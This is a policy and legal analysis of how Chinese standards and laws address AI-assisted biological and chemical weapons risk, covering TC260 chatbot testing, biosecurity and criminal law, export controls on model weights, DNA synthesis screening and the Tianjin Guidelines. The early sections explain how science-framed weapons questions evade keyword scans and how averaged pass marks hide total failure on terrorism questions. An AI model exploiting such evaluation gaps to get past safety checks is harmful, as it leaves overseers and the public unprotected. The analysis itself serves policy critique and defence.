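| Test of the model's answers | 2,000 questions, with 50 for each core-values or discrimination risk and 20 for each other risk; at least 1,000 drawn at random | 90% of answers free of listed risks | If the provider has written such a question |
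| Questions to refuse | 500, with 20 for each core-values or discrimination risk; at least 300 drawn | At least 95% refused | If the provider has written such a question |
| Questions to answer | 500, on subjects such as Chinese culture, history, gender and health; at least 300 drawn | At most 5% refused | No |

Once the service is running, the provider must scan what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means. The scan would probably flag a blunt request for help with a weapon of mass destruction as other prohibited content. If it didn't, the model should refuse the request, since the standard requires refusal of questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content. The provider must also suspend users who repeatedly make such requests. In February 2024 the limit was three in a row or five in a day, but the final standard lets each provider set its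 own.

A weapons-related question that reads like ordinary science may contain no listed keyword and is not obviously extreme. The standard requires the model to answer all questions outside the two categories for refusal. It also calls for answers that agree with common scientific knowledge and are useful to the user, so a correct and helpful answer would count in the model's favour unless a reviewer recognised the danger. This is the dual-use problem, and the standard sets no threshold for when scientific help becomes help with a weapon.

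The pass marks are also averages over all subjects, so they reveal little about a model's performance on any one of them. If a provider writes only the minimum 50 questions on terrorism in a bank of 2,000, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The model may fail 100 questions in all, so it could fail every question on terrorism and still pass with 97.5% if it got the rest right. The refusal test has the same weakness. A draw of 300 from a minimum bank would include about 12 terrorism questions, and the pass mark allows 15 wrong answers. A real provider might well write more questions, and a model that bad on terrorism would probably do badly on other subjects too, but the scoring does not guarantee that anyone would notice.

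For weapons the test is weaker still. The catch-all heading needs its own 50 questions, but they could all be about drugs or fraud.

The results also depend on who writes and marks the questions. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that developers may commission a third-party assessment. The 2024 document also let them assess themselves, but at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign an in-house report. GB/T 45654-2025 has no such signature rule. It puts the 90% threshold for safe answers in the main text, but the refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference".

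### Whether general bans are enough

A defender of the Chinese approach could reasonably reply that weapons do not need their own heading. The risk list does not name drug manufacture or fraud either, and that does not mean a chatbot may teach them. A general heading for everything the law prohibits is a sensible way to avoid listing every crime, and it can cover new offences without a new standard. Providers can also include keywords about weapons on their own initiative, because the quotas for specific risks account for only 2,500 of the required 10,000 keywords and leave the other 7,500 to the provider's judgement.

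This argument is convincing about what is legal, because a provider whose model gives a user real help in making a weapon will struggle to claim that the rules allowed it. It is much less convincing about whether the tests would find such a model before launch. The standard counts answers that contain forbidden content, and correct refusals of blunt questions, however many, don't measure uplift, which is how much the model helps someone make a weapon. Measuring that would take questions written by people who know the science, or a trial with beginners. Without either, a high pass rate is evidence of little more than that the model refuses obvious requests.

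GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard. In *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection*, the lawyers Li and Zhou write that proposed changes to another recommended standard are non-binding but likely to shape compliance and enforcement. The same is probably true here, so a weapons heading would have had some practical effect, and the loss of the February 2024 sentence matters more than its vague wording might suggest.

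### New standards and drafts in 2026

TC260's work since then has mostly addressed other risks. *AI Safety in China #26* lists the six priorities the committee published in April 2026: grading AI applications by risk, assessing companies' security capability, human-like AI services, agents, safety guardrails, and data and personal information. None mentions weapons, although a standard on guardrails could cover them. According to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), the committee's May 2026 ethics guide has three minimum requirements: keeping humans in control, preventing the misuse of data, and looking after vulnerable groups.

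A draft standard on classifying and grading AI applications may matter more in the long run because regulators could later attach binding obligations to it, as China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* points out. TC260's July requests for help with sector guides covered finance, healthcare and broadcasting, but not biological research, where a weapons question would most naturally arise.

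TC260's September 2025 guide to AI emergency response has a similar gap. It sets out how to classify, grade and respond to security incidents, but according to *AI Safety in China #23*, it does not explicitly address frontier risks, the dangers specific to the most advanced models. A company that discovered its model had helped someone work towards a weapon would have a general procedure to follow, but no category specific to that kind of incident.

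Ethics review might catch risks that testing a model's answers misses. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that in April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. These committees review projects in advance, so a committee could in principle object to a plan to train a model on dangerous biological data. The measures also cover research institutes that never offer a public chatbot.

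Regulators have moved fastest on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued guidelines that list data poisoning, manipulation of algorithms, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control" as risks. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. The authorities are therefore willing to use the strongest kind of standard for a risk from advanced AI. However, the reported concern is agents that escape control, and there is no sign yet of a mandatory standard on weapons knowledge.

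That may change. A brief in *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) was headlined with the news that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of AI combined with biology and of loss of control. The brief and TC260's Framework 3.0 both appeared in September 2026. Neither the regulator's warning nor the framework is binding. China dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda, though a foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that research on broader AI legislation was speeding up. A modest duty would not require a new law. If the standard's drafters added weapons to the core-values group, the existing quotas would require at least 200 keywords, 50 test questions and 20 refusal questions on the subject, though these would test refusals rather than uplift.

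## Chinese law on biosecurity, export control and weapons offences

A person in China who used AI to work towards a biological or chemical weapon would break the same laws as someone who used a textbook, even though those laws do not mention AI. However, most of them take effect once there is something physical to register, inspect or seize, and AI is likely to be most useful before then.

### Terrorism and weapons in one chapter

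Chapter VII of the Biosecurity Law covers both bioterrorism and biological weapons. Article 61 bans developing, manufacturing, acquiring, storing, possessing or using biological weapons. It also bans instigating, financing or assisting others to develop or acquire them "in any way". The ban applies regardless of the person's motive or employer, so it covers a poisoner who falls outside the law's definition of bioterrorism, if what he makes counts as a biological weapon.

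For AI companies, the ban on assistance matters most. Read literally, it could cover a company whose chatbot gave a user real help. But Chinese criminal law punishes negligence only where a provision expressly provides for it, so a developer that knew nothing of the user's plans would probably not face prosecution under the ban.

Article 62 requires State Council departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could be used for bioterrorism or biological weapons. Under Article 63, civilian departments and military organs monitor the import, export, purchase, production and transfer of these items. The same lists apply to both terrorists and weapons programmes. The use of control lists suggests that the law treats misuse as a proliferation problem, even though bioterrorism comes first in the chapter's title. Because the lists may include "technology", departments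 could probably add design software without amending the law.

In Article 10, the National People's Congress made the central leading body for national security responsible for strategy and for setting up a coordination mechanism. The health, science and agriculture departments handle most enforcement, and none of them is the main regulator of chatbots.

The law's chapter on liability sets no penalty for breaking the weapons ban. Article 82 provides only that violations amounting to a crime bring criminal liability, so prosecutors have to charge an offence under the Criminal Law.

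### Research, laboratories and fines

The law covers legitimate research in more detail. Article 36 divides biotechnology research and development into high, medium and low risk, according to the potential harm to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. Only legal persons established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work. They must obtain approval or file a record, and must also assess the risks and prepare an emergency plan.

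Individuals may not set up a pathogen laboratory, experiment on pathogens, or buy or hold the "important equipment and special biological factors" on the control lists. Organisations that buy listed items must register them so that officials can trace them. Experiments on highly pathogenic microbes need a high-level laboratory and approval from provincial or higher authorities. Police supervise security at these laboratories, and the laboratory director must approve everyone who enters. These rules are useful against misuse because they apply whatever a person's motive.

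| Breach of the Biosecurity Law | Administrative penalty |
|---|---|
| Prohibited biotechnology research or application (Art. 74) | Fine of 1–10 million yuan, or 10–20 times illegal gains of 1 million yuan or more; a ban of ten years or life for those responsible |
| Failing to follow national security norms for biotechnology research (Art. 75) | Order to correct and a warning; possible fine of 20,000–200,000 yuan |
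| Pathogen experiment at the wrong laboratory level or without approval (Art. 76) | Order to stop, loss of the pathogens and a warning; dismissal after serious consequences |
| Releasing used laboratory animals into the market (Art. 77) | Fine of 200,000–1 million yuan, or 5–10 times larger illegal gains |
| Unregistered purchase of listed items, or an individual holding them or running a pathogen laboratory (Art. 78) | Confiscation of gains and a warning; possible fine of 100,000–1 million yuan |
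| Unapproved collection of human genetic resources (Art. 79) | Fine of 500,000–5 million yuan, or 5–10 times illegal gains of 1 million yuan or more |

The fines are oddly distributed. The smallest fine for selling laboratory animals equals the largest fine for ignoring the security norms on research (Article 75), and the smallest fine for collecting genetic material without approval is more than double that amount. Article 75 presumably covers some minor lapses, but the differences suggest that legislators worried a good deal about who controls Chinese genetic resources.

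An official report of stronger biosecurity enforcement may have nothing to do with weapons. According to Mondaq's *我国生物安全及人类遗传资源监管合规要点综述（2026版）* (2026), an overview of compliance rules, the 2024 amendment mainly moved responsibilities between departments, putting the health authorities in charge of human genetic resources. Those authorities revised the detailed rules in November 2026. To illustrate the concern, Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* describes a smuggling ring that had sent more than 100,000 blood samples abroad.

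### The offences a prosecutor could use

The Criminal Law has no offence named after biological or chemical weapons. It relies on general offences against public security and some newer offences concerning terrorism and computer networks.

| Conduct | Article | Sentence | Terrorist aim needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegally making, trading, transporting or storing poisons, radioactive substances or pathogens, so as to endanger public security | 125 | 3–10 years; in serious cases from 10 years to death | No |
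| Releasing such substances | 114 and 115 | 3–10 years without serious harm; otherwise from 10 years to death | No |
| Preparing a terrorist act, including by planning it or obtaining dangerous articles | 120-2 | Up to 5 years; more in serious cases | Yes |
| Teaching criminal methods | 295 | Up to 5 years; life in the gravest cases | No |
| Setting up a website or chat group to teach criminal methods or make prohibited articles | 287-1 | Up to 3 years | No |

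An ordinary poisoner therefore faces the same sentence as a terrorist once he has made or released the poison. Before that, planning an attack is a complete offence only if the planner is a terrorist. Otherwise it counts as preparation for another crime, which courts may punish more lightly or not at all. A record of someone asking a chatbot for help would be good evidence of planning, but would carry more legal weight if the prosecutor could also prove a terrorist aim.

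The Counter-Terrorism Law defines that aim more broadly than the Biosecurity Law, including ideological and other purposes as well as political ones. It also requires organisations that handle pathogens to keep them out of illegal channels, and internet companies to stop the spread of terrorist and extremist content. The duty on internet companies, like the content rules for chatbots, might not cover a dangerous answer that reads as ordinary science.

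Article 295 seems to apply to the developer of an AI system that teaches someone to make a weapon only if the developer intended the teaching, since the system itself cannot commit a crime. Companies face a more realistic risk under Article 286-1, which punishes network service providers that refuse a regulator's order to correct security failings, if serious consequences follow. The regulator therefore has to notice the problem before a company can be liable under that article.

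### Export controls on goods, data and chemicals

The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, is the main statute implementing the export controls required by Resolution 1540. It covers dual-use, military and nuclear items, including technologies, services and related technical data. An unlicensed export can bring a fine of up to ten times the transaction's value.

Detailed regulations on dual-use items and a single control list took effect on 1 December 2024. The regulations replaced four sets of rules, on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile items. TC260 had used the same four headings three months earlier in Framework 1.0, which is further evidence that the framework's list came from export control.

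Article 12 of the law also requires exporters to apply for a licence for an unlisted item if they know or should know, or the authorities have told them, that it may endanger national security or be used for terrorism or for weapons of mass destruction or their delivery. This clause addresses proliferation and terrorism together, and it could cover an unlisted AI tool. However, it depends on what the exporter knows about the use, and a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download usually knows nothing about its users.

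China's Ministry of Commerce also publishes a yearly catalogue of the dual-use goods and technologies that need an import or export licence. The current edition, *2026年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It has about 70 more controlled items than the 2025 edition, according to China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items and Technology Import/Export License Management Catalogue* (2026).

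Growth in the lists does not prove growing concern about weapons of mass destruction. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, reported that in July 2026 the commerce ministry placed 14 European Union entities on its control list, citing national security and non-proliferation duties. "Non-proliferation" is a standard legal ground in such notices, so the term alone is a weak sign of concern about these weapons.

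Separate regulations, first issued in 1995, divide controlled chemicals into four classes: chemicals that can serve as weapons, precursors to them, the main raw materials for making them, and a broad group of other organic chemicals. Companies may make chemicals in the first class only with approval and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. The import and export rules also cover production technology and special equipment, but within China the regulations apply to the chemicals, not to explanations of how to make them.

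### Software, technical data and model weights

The dual-use list has separate classes for software and technology, so a computer program can be a controlled item. Technical data for producing a listed pathogen or toxin would probably need an export licence. A general biological design model is harder to classify because software and technology entries usually refer to particular listed equipment or materials, whereas the model can work on countless sequences, nearly all of them harmless. Unless an entry describes that kind of software, only the broad clause in Article 12 is likely to cover it.

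The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export, a separate list, deals with AI models more directly. It bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. Unlisted technologies can be exported freely once the contract is registered, as Global Times' *China updates tech export control catalogue* explains. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the laws behind the catalogue are not part of the dual-use control regime. A model could therefore be covered by one list but not the other.

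On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and five in biomedicine. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) reports that a large model's weights and other core technology would need an export licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten on specified public evaluations.

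These thresholds measure general capability and would miss most specialised biology models. Evo 2, an American model trained on DNA sequences, has 40 billion parameters, a fiftieth of the proposed figure. A Chinese model of that size would not need a licence on the basis of its parameter count, whatever its capabilities in pathogen biology.

*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that the draft would also ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on its "important data". There are some exceptions, including one for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. A model trained on restricted pathogen data might therefore need a licence if officials had classified the data as important, but a model trained on public genome databases would not.

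The most specific biological entry would ban exports of certain techniques for genetically modifying pathogens or giving them new or stronger properties by repeatedly growing them under chosen conditions. The exceptions for other biomedical technologies would not apply to these techniques. The entry might cover a file that described such a technique in detail, but I doubt that it would cover an AI model that could generate one when prompted.

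In explaining these entries, the commerce ministry was more explicit about who might misuse AI for hacking than about who might misuse biology. In answers reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it warned that AI for generating malicious code could fall into the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities". For pathogen technology, it cited human health and national biosecurity without naming an actor.

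Published weights face the lightest controls. The proposed AI entries exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. This exclusion would not cover the first release of a restricted model, but that release would qualify for automatic licensing. The approach suits a trade policy that favours open models, but it does little to prevent misuse.

The draft was still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But since 16 October exporters have had to register the listed technologies before sending them abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this interim duty in earlier revisions. Because the duty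 requires registration rather than approval, an exporter who registers the pathogen techniques may send them abroad until the ban takes effect, unless another law prevents it.

### DNA synthesis and ethics review

Companies that make DNA to order turn digital designs into physical samples. Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025) write in *基因合成筛查的机制及应用*, a review of gene synthesis screening from Tianjin University, that no national law yet explicitly requires these companies to check customers and orders. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reported in 2026 that China still had no mandatory national screening system, and neither did the United States.

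Large DNA synthesis companies often screen orders voluntarily. The Chinese companies BGI and GenScript, for example, belong to an international consortium whose members commit to checking both sequences and customers. Smaller companies are the greater concern. ChinaTalk reports that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, but Zhang (2025), in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, puts its share of the market by value at only about an eighth in 2023. This suggests that many Chinese providers are small, and Zhang lists very low profit margins among the obstacles to screening.

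Zhang's survey of the Chinese industry, which ran until March 2025, found large differences between firms. Some screened sequences of 50 nucleotides (DNA letters) or more, while others screened only those of 200 or more. Some updated their databases of dangerous sequences only once a year. Companies relied too heavily on the customer's identity, had too little expert judgement, and applied lower standards to domestic orders than to international ones. The lower domestic standards are consistent with the pressure to screen coming from abroad.

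Existing law might already support a duty to screen. Wang and colleagues argue that screening would help companies meet their obligations under the Biosecurity Law to identify risks and trace important equipment and biological materials. ChinaTalk suggests that the monitoring duty in Article 63 could be a legal basis. Both readings are plausible, but a company is unlikely to be fined for failing to screen, because no rule describes the check.

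Politics is also an obstacle. American guidance relies on American export control lists, so a Chinese firm that adopts a foreign screening platform may end up enforcing US restrictions on its own customers. Wang and colleagues therefore want China to build its own system, and suggest screening orders locally first and assessing the security of order data that leaves the country. They also favour common international standards, which may be hard to combine with a separate national list of dangerous sequences.

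Ethics review fills only part of the gap. China's general measures on science ethics review, in force since December 2023, require institutions to set up a committee if their work in the life sciences, medicine or AI touches on sensitive ethical questions. Outside experts must re-examine certain projects, including the synthesis of new species with major effects on health or the environment. A project to build a sequence design tool does not clearly fall in this category, because it synthesises nothing. The AI ethics measures of April 2026 could subject the tool to committee review, but no committee oversees an amateur working alone. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines would not bind the amateur either, because they are a voluntary code for scientists.

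The State Council's *生物医学新技术临床研究和临床转化应用管理条例* (2025), in force since May 2026, covers new biomedical techniques that act on human cells or molecules to assess health or to prevent or treat disease. It requires academic and ethics review before clinical research, but work on a pathogen for hostile purposes would fall outside its definition of these techniques. According to Mondaq, the National Health Commission took over the review of plans for high-level pathogen laboratories after a December 2024 revision of the laboratory regulation.

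### One case, from design to export

Suppose that a person in China with no institution behind him downloads an AI tool and uses it to design a harmful biological sequence.

| Stage | Law that applies | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Ban on developing biological weapons; terrorism or preparation offences if prosecutors can prove intent | No approval, filing or check that clearly covers computer work |
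| Ordering DNA | Registration of listed items; ban on individuals buying them | No explicit duty on the supplier to screen the sequence |
| Laboratory work | Ban on individual pathogen work; laboratory approvals; Article 125 of the Criminal Law | A new organism may not match an existing list |
| Export | Dual-use licence for listed items and data; Article 12 for suspected weapons use | Online access to the tool is not a technology export under the October draft |

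How the law applies to the design stage depends largely on whether computer work counts as biotechnology research. Article 85 defines such research as recognising, transforming, synthesising and using living things through science and engineering. A broad reading of "recognising" would include modelling a sequence on a computer, which an individual could then do only if it were low-risk. A narrower reading would require work with an organism or biological material, and so would exclude work on a computer file. The narrower reading seems more natural because the duties attached to such research, such as tracing equipment and planning for emergencies, suit laboratory work better than computer work.

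A buyer who orders DNA breaks the law if the product is on a control list. But the supplier may not find out, because it has no explicit duty to check the sequence against a list of dangerous ones. Making this check mandatory would help regardless of which AI model produced the design, even if the model's developer could no longer control it.

The laboratory stage has the strictest rules, and the person breaks them just by working alone. If he worked inside an institution, the outcome would depend more on how the institution classified the organism. Wang and colleagues warn that synthesis increasingly produces genes and microbes that do not fit existing categories. The Biosecurity Law partly addresses this because its approval rule also covers "suspected highly pathogenic" microbes, but that only helps if someone suspects the microbe is highly pathogenic.

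Whether an export needs a licence depends partly on the form of the transfer. Exporting a sample of a listed pathogen requires a licence, and exporting instructions for producing it most likely does too. Under the commerce ministry's explanation of the October draft, giving someone abroad access to the tool through a website would not count as exporting the model, even if the model is above the thresholds. Only the broad clause on weapons and terrorism might then apply, and the authorities would have to show that the provider knew, or should have known, what the other person wanted the tool for.

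## The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

Chinese law has no check that clearly applies to someone designing a harmful organism on a computer. A professional code could apply at that stage, because it relies on the judgement of the people doing the work rather than on inspection of physical samples. The code China has promoted abroad is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, a voluntary set of ten principles from July 2021. The guidelines address the deliberate misuse of biology but do not mention AI.

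### A Chinese proposal and a joint text

In 2006 the parties to the BWC agreed that codes of conduct help raise scientists' awareness, and called on governments to support such codes. The Chinese government proposed a model code for biologists in 2015, according to Yin's *Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University Join Hands*. China and Pakistan then submitted a working paper to the treaty's Review Conference in 2016. Scholars at Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy drafted it with support from the foreign and science ministries, according to Zhao's *Building up the defense line* (2022).

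According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China also proposed a non-proliferation regime at that conference, covering export control and international cooperation in biology. Its controls on trade between countries would complement the proposed code for conduct inside the laboratory.

A follow-up paper was issued in 2018, and about 100 people from more than 20 countries attended a workshop in Tianjin that year. *Building and implementing a multi-level system of ethical code for biologists* (Xue, Shang and Zhang, 2021) reports that participants discussed basic principles, whom a code should cover and how to put it into practice, but reached no consensus. A former chair of BWC meetings suggested naming the proposal after Tianjin.

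According to Zhao, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 academies of science, engineering and medicine, offered at the end of 2020 to rework the Chinese draft jointly. The three partners held online workshops in April and May 2021. In *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists*, Wang, Song and Zhang (2021) count more than 20 scientists from 16 countries at these workshops. The Chinese ambassador's covering letter to the UN, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2021), gives 21 countries, a figure that may include the countries of people consulted in other ways.

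The US and Chinese governments were both involved in the guidelines. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* mentions close liaison with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. The project page, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*, lists a State Department office as a supporter. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the finished text on 7 July 2021.

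China presented the Guidelines in Geneva that September, during a dispute with Washington over the origins of Covid-19. Bugos (2021) reports in *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* that the State Department called the academies' endorsement "an excellent first step" but did not comment on China's presentation. In April, the department had raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions.

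### The ten principles

The full English text is in China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022), a BWC paper that Brazil co-sponsored.

| Principle | What scientists and institutions should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Ethical standards | Use biology for peaceful purposes and guard against malicious misuse, including harm to the environment |
| 2. Laws and norms | Know and obey domestic and international law, including the ban on biological weapons, and help to improve legislation |
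| 3. Responsible conduct of research | Prevent misconduct, be aware that biology has weapons uses, and prevent the misuse of products, data, expertise and equipment |
| 4. Respect for research participants | Protect the welfare of human and non-human participants |
| 5. Research process management | Consider biosecurity at every stage; set up oversight and operating rules |
| 6. Education and training | Keep staff trained in the law and in ethics, with help from other fields such as the social sciences |
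| 7. Research findings dissemination | Balance benefit against harm when publishing; this applies to journals too |
| 8. Public engagement | Explain benefits and risks to the public, and work together against the misuse of knowledge, tools and technologies |
| 9. Role of institutions | Ensure that nobody uses expertise, equipment or facilities for harm; monitor risks and train scientists |
| 10. International cooperation | Share good practice and offer expert help against biosecurity threats |

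Most of the principles bear on weapons, but Principle 4 covers ordinary research ethics and has little to do with them. A closing paragraph explains that the Guidelines focus on intentional misuse, though preventing accidents is "equally important". This clarifies the Chinese title, because the term *shengwu anquan* can refer to protection against either.

Principle 5 affects researchers' daily work the most. It applies at all stages of research, so it would cover designing a sequence on a computer, before anyone orders DNA or enters a laboratory. Before building a design tool, a research group following the principle would consider how someone might misuse it. The principle does not specify which risks should stop a project.

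Under Principle 7, scientists and journals should share the benefits of research widely while minimising the potential risks of publishing it. Releasing the weights of a biological AI model is arguably a form of dissemination, so the principle would call for some judgement before release. China's proposed export rules for AI, by contrast, exclude technology that is already public through open-source release. Principle 7 doesn't explain how to weigh the benefits of publication against the risks, and researchers who are keen to publish will usually see the benefits more easily.

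Under Principle 9, institutions should "ensure" that nobody uses their expertise, equipment and facilities for illegal, harmful or malicious purposes, and "ensure" is the strongest verb in the document. The principle covers funders and regulators as well as laboratories. Its list of expertise, equipment and facilities omits data, which Principle 3 includes.

### What "data" and "expertise" could cover

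The Guidelines do not mention artificial intelligence, computation or design software. They could therefore apply to AI only through their general wording, especially Principle 3's list of "biological products, data, expertise, or equipment".

"Data" plainly includes genetic sequences and experimental results, whether a person or a machine learns from them. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 calls on developers to keep sensitive weapons-related data out of training sets. A laboratory that followed Principle 3 could decline to give them such data, which would help developers who cannot recognise dangerous biology themselves, but it could do nothing about data it had already published.

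"Expertise" is less clear. In English it usually belongs to a person, so it would cover a biologist who advises an AI company or corrects a model's answers, but probably not the model. The Chinese text uses *zhuanye zhishi*, literally "specialised knowledge", which a model could more plausibly contain. On that reading, the principle would call for measures against misuse of the model itself. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this in mid-2021, before chatbots were in wide use.

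Principle 3 also leaves open who should act. The English sentence is "Measures should be taken", and the Chinese has no subject either.

The English version of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines defines a scientist as anyone whose work "includes biological science", in companies as well as universities, and extends the term to people who fund, manage and oversee research. This would include a team training an AI model on protein data. The Chinese version defines scientists as practitioners in the various fields of biological science, which fits a software engineer on that team less well. Neither definition covers a company that builds a general chatbot, though either might cover biologists the company hires to test it.

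### Professional responsibility

On the report's six questions, the Guidelines are weaker than the AI framework in describing the threat but comparable in the remedies they offer. They mention biological weapons but refer only to "malicious purposes", without identifying an actor or explaining how AI would help. They are not binding, and although they include countermeasures such as oversight, training and care in publishing, they give outsiders no test for judging whether a laboratory has complied.

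The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines do not identify who might misuse research, partly because they focus on scientists, whose legitimate work someone else might misuse, and propose professional responsibility as the remedy. They are not framed around terrorism or proliferation. The introduction does refer to the "development and proliferation" of biological weapons and to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but the Guidelines contain no control lists.

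In the Chinese journal article *全球生物安全治理中的科学家行为准则探究* (2024), Xue, a law scholar at Tianjin University, connects this approach to non-state actors, arguing that advances in biotechnology have shifted the BWC's non-proliferation work towards them and away from states. Xue also stresses that people in biology have far more autonomy than people in the nuclear field, which makes scientists the first line of defence. This argument is reasonable, because a government can guard a small number of nuclear sites but cannot watch every biologist with a computer.

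Unlike either version of the AI framework, the Tianjin Guidelines cover honest scientists who unknowingly help a terrorist. A code of conduct can reach these scientists, and it can make a dishonest scientist's colleagues more alert. It will not deter anyone who has already decided to build a weapon, and an amateur with a downloaded model may never have heard of it.

The Guidelines give scientists less direct instructions than some earlier codes do. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, an article about a Swiss initiative, draws common rules from eight codes, including one to "report and document risks". *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* recounts that a 2005 statement by the InterAcademy Panel, an earlier body of science academies, called on scientists to refuse research with only harmful consequences. The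 Guidelines contain no instruction to report a worrying project or to refuse such research.

The drafters would answer that the Guidelines are material for other codes. Wang, Song and Zhang describe them as "inherently adaptable to diverse contexts", and an institution can add a reporting rule. This is a fair defence of the Guidelines' brevity, but it means that their effect depends almost entirely on the codes others write.

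### Whether voluntary codes work

Xue sorts codes of conduct into three types. Ideal codes state what scientists should believe in, and these codes rely on conscience. Educational codes add specific advice. Enforceable codes define acceptable conduct and usually connect to national law. The Tianjin Guidelines fall between the first two types. They could become enforceable, because their introduction encourages governments to put elements of them into regulations.

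Xue argues for such "soft law" on the grounds that legislation is costly to make and slow to punish, while biotechnology changes quickly. *Pathogen Security* makes a similar argument from American experience. The genetic engineering guidelines that followed a 1975 conference at Asilomar forbade some experiments, and officials could update them as scientific opinion changed. By acting early, scientists avoided restrictive legislation.

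The Tianjin text also lacks the means of enforcement that its American precedent had. The American guidelines governed all genetic engineering work at institutions that took federal money for it, so a laboratory that ignored them risked losing funding. A Chinese ministry could similarly make research grants conditional on following the Tianjin principles, which would probably improve compliance more than another endorsement would.

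Little empirical research links codes of conduct in the life sciences to better behaviour, as Xue, Shang and Zhang acknowledge. Two of the three work at the Tianjin centre that drafted the original proposal, so they had no reason to exaggerate the problem. They also cite a criticism of the Dutch code, that such rules can reduce moral awareness to compliance.

They reply that a code needs certain conditions to succeed. They draw on a 2011 report by an American advisory board, which called for strong institutions and resources, firm commitment with active promotion, and discussion that shows how a code works in practice. These conditions are sensible, but they make the claim hard to test, since anyone can blame a code's failure on weak institutions.

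In *Biosecurity Education in Support of the Tianjin Guidelines*, Shang and Dando report a survey of earlier projects that taught scientists about biosecurity. The survey's researchers estimated that there had been at most about 100 such projects worldwide since 2000, and received 26 replies. Most organisers were academic life scientists, so some experienced teachers exist. But few projects had translated their materials out of English, and few had involved specialists in ethics. These results are only a rough guide, because the sample was small and not random. Even so, 100 projects is a small number compared with the need. Shang and Dando quote the World Health Organization's remark that the world has millions of life scientists and few of them know how to manage these risks.

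### The 2022 Review Conference

Xue argues that earlier codes stayed regional and fragmented because no authoritative international body backed them. The BWC was the obvious candidate. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct* (2021), China and Pakistan asked the Review Conference to endorse the Guidelines and encourage their voluntary use. They also asked that later meetings exchange experience of spreading the Guidelines and report to the next Review Conference. They repeated both requests with Brazil in 2022. The second request may have mattered more, because it would have produced a public record of what countries had done.

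At an earlier meeting of experts, many states supported the Guidelines and favoured endorsing them, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) urged governments to endorse them at the conference. Tianjin University reported that the Chinese foreign ministry sponsored an event on the Guidelines in Geneva on 29 November.

The Review Conference did not endorse the Tianjin Guidelines. According to CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), endorsement had broad support, but negotiators removed it while trying to reach consensus, along with a proposed database on assistance and every reference to gender. The conference also ended without its usual political declaration or review of the treaty's articles, after bitter disagreement over Russian allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. CBW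 Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) calls the result "consensus by deletion".

Neither report identifies who objected to the Guidelines, or whether anyone objected to their content. Under a consensus rule, a single government can block a text, and a government may give up one item to save another, so the outcome is weak evidence of opposition to the Guidelines. Three days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that the Guidelines had "received wide support" (CGTN, 2022). This was accurate, but it did not give them the treaty's authority.

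### The Hague precedent

Supporters of the Tianjin text hoped to repeat the success of The Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists, which the OPCW commissioned in 2015. An appeal for the Tianjin text on the InterAcademy Partnership's website credits part of that success to OPCW support, and notes that major professional associations built the Hague guidelines into the training of chemists.

The comparison is encouraging about what associations can achieve, but less so about treaties. The BWC has no counterpart to the OPCW, and Lentzos reports in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that the 2022 conference raised the full-time staff of the BWC's support unit from three to four. Four people could not promote a code as the OPCW had. In the appeal, "success" means that chemists adopted and taught the guidelines, which does not show that the guidelines reduced the misuse of chemistry.

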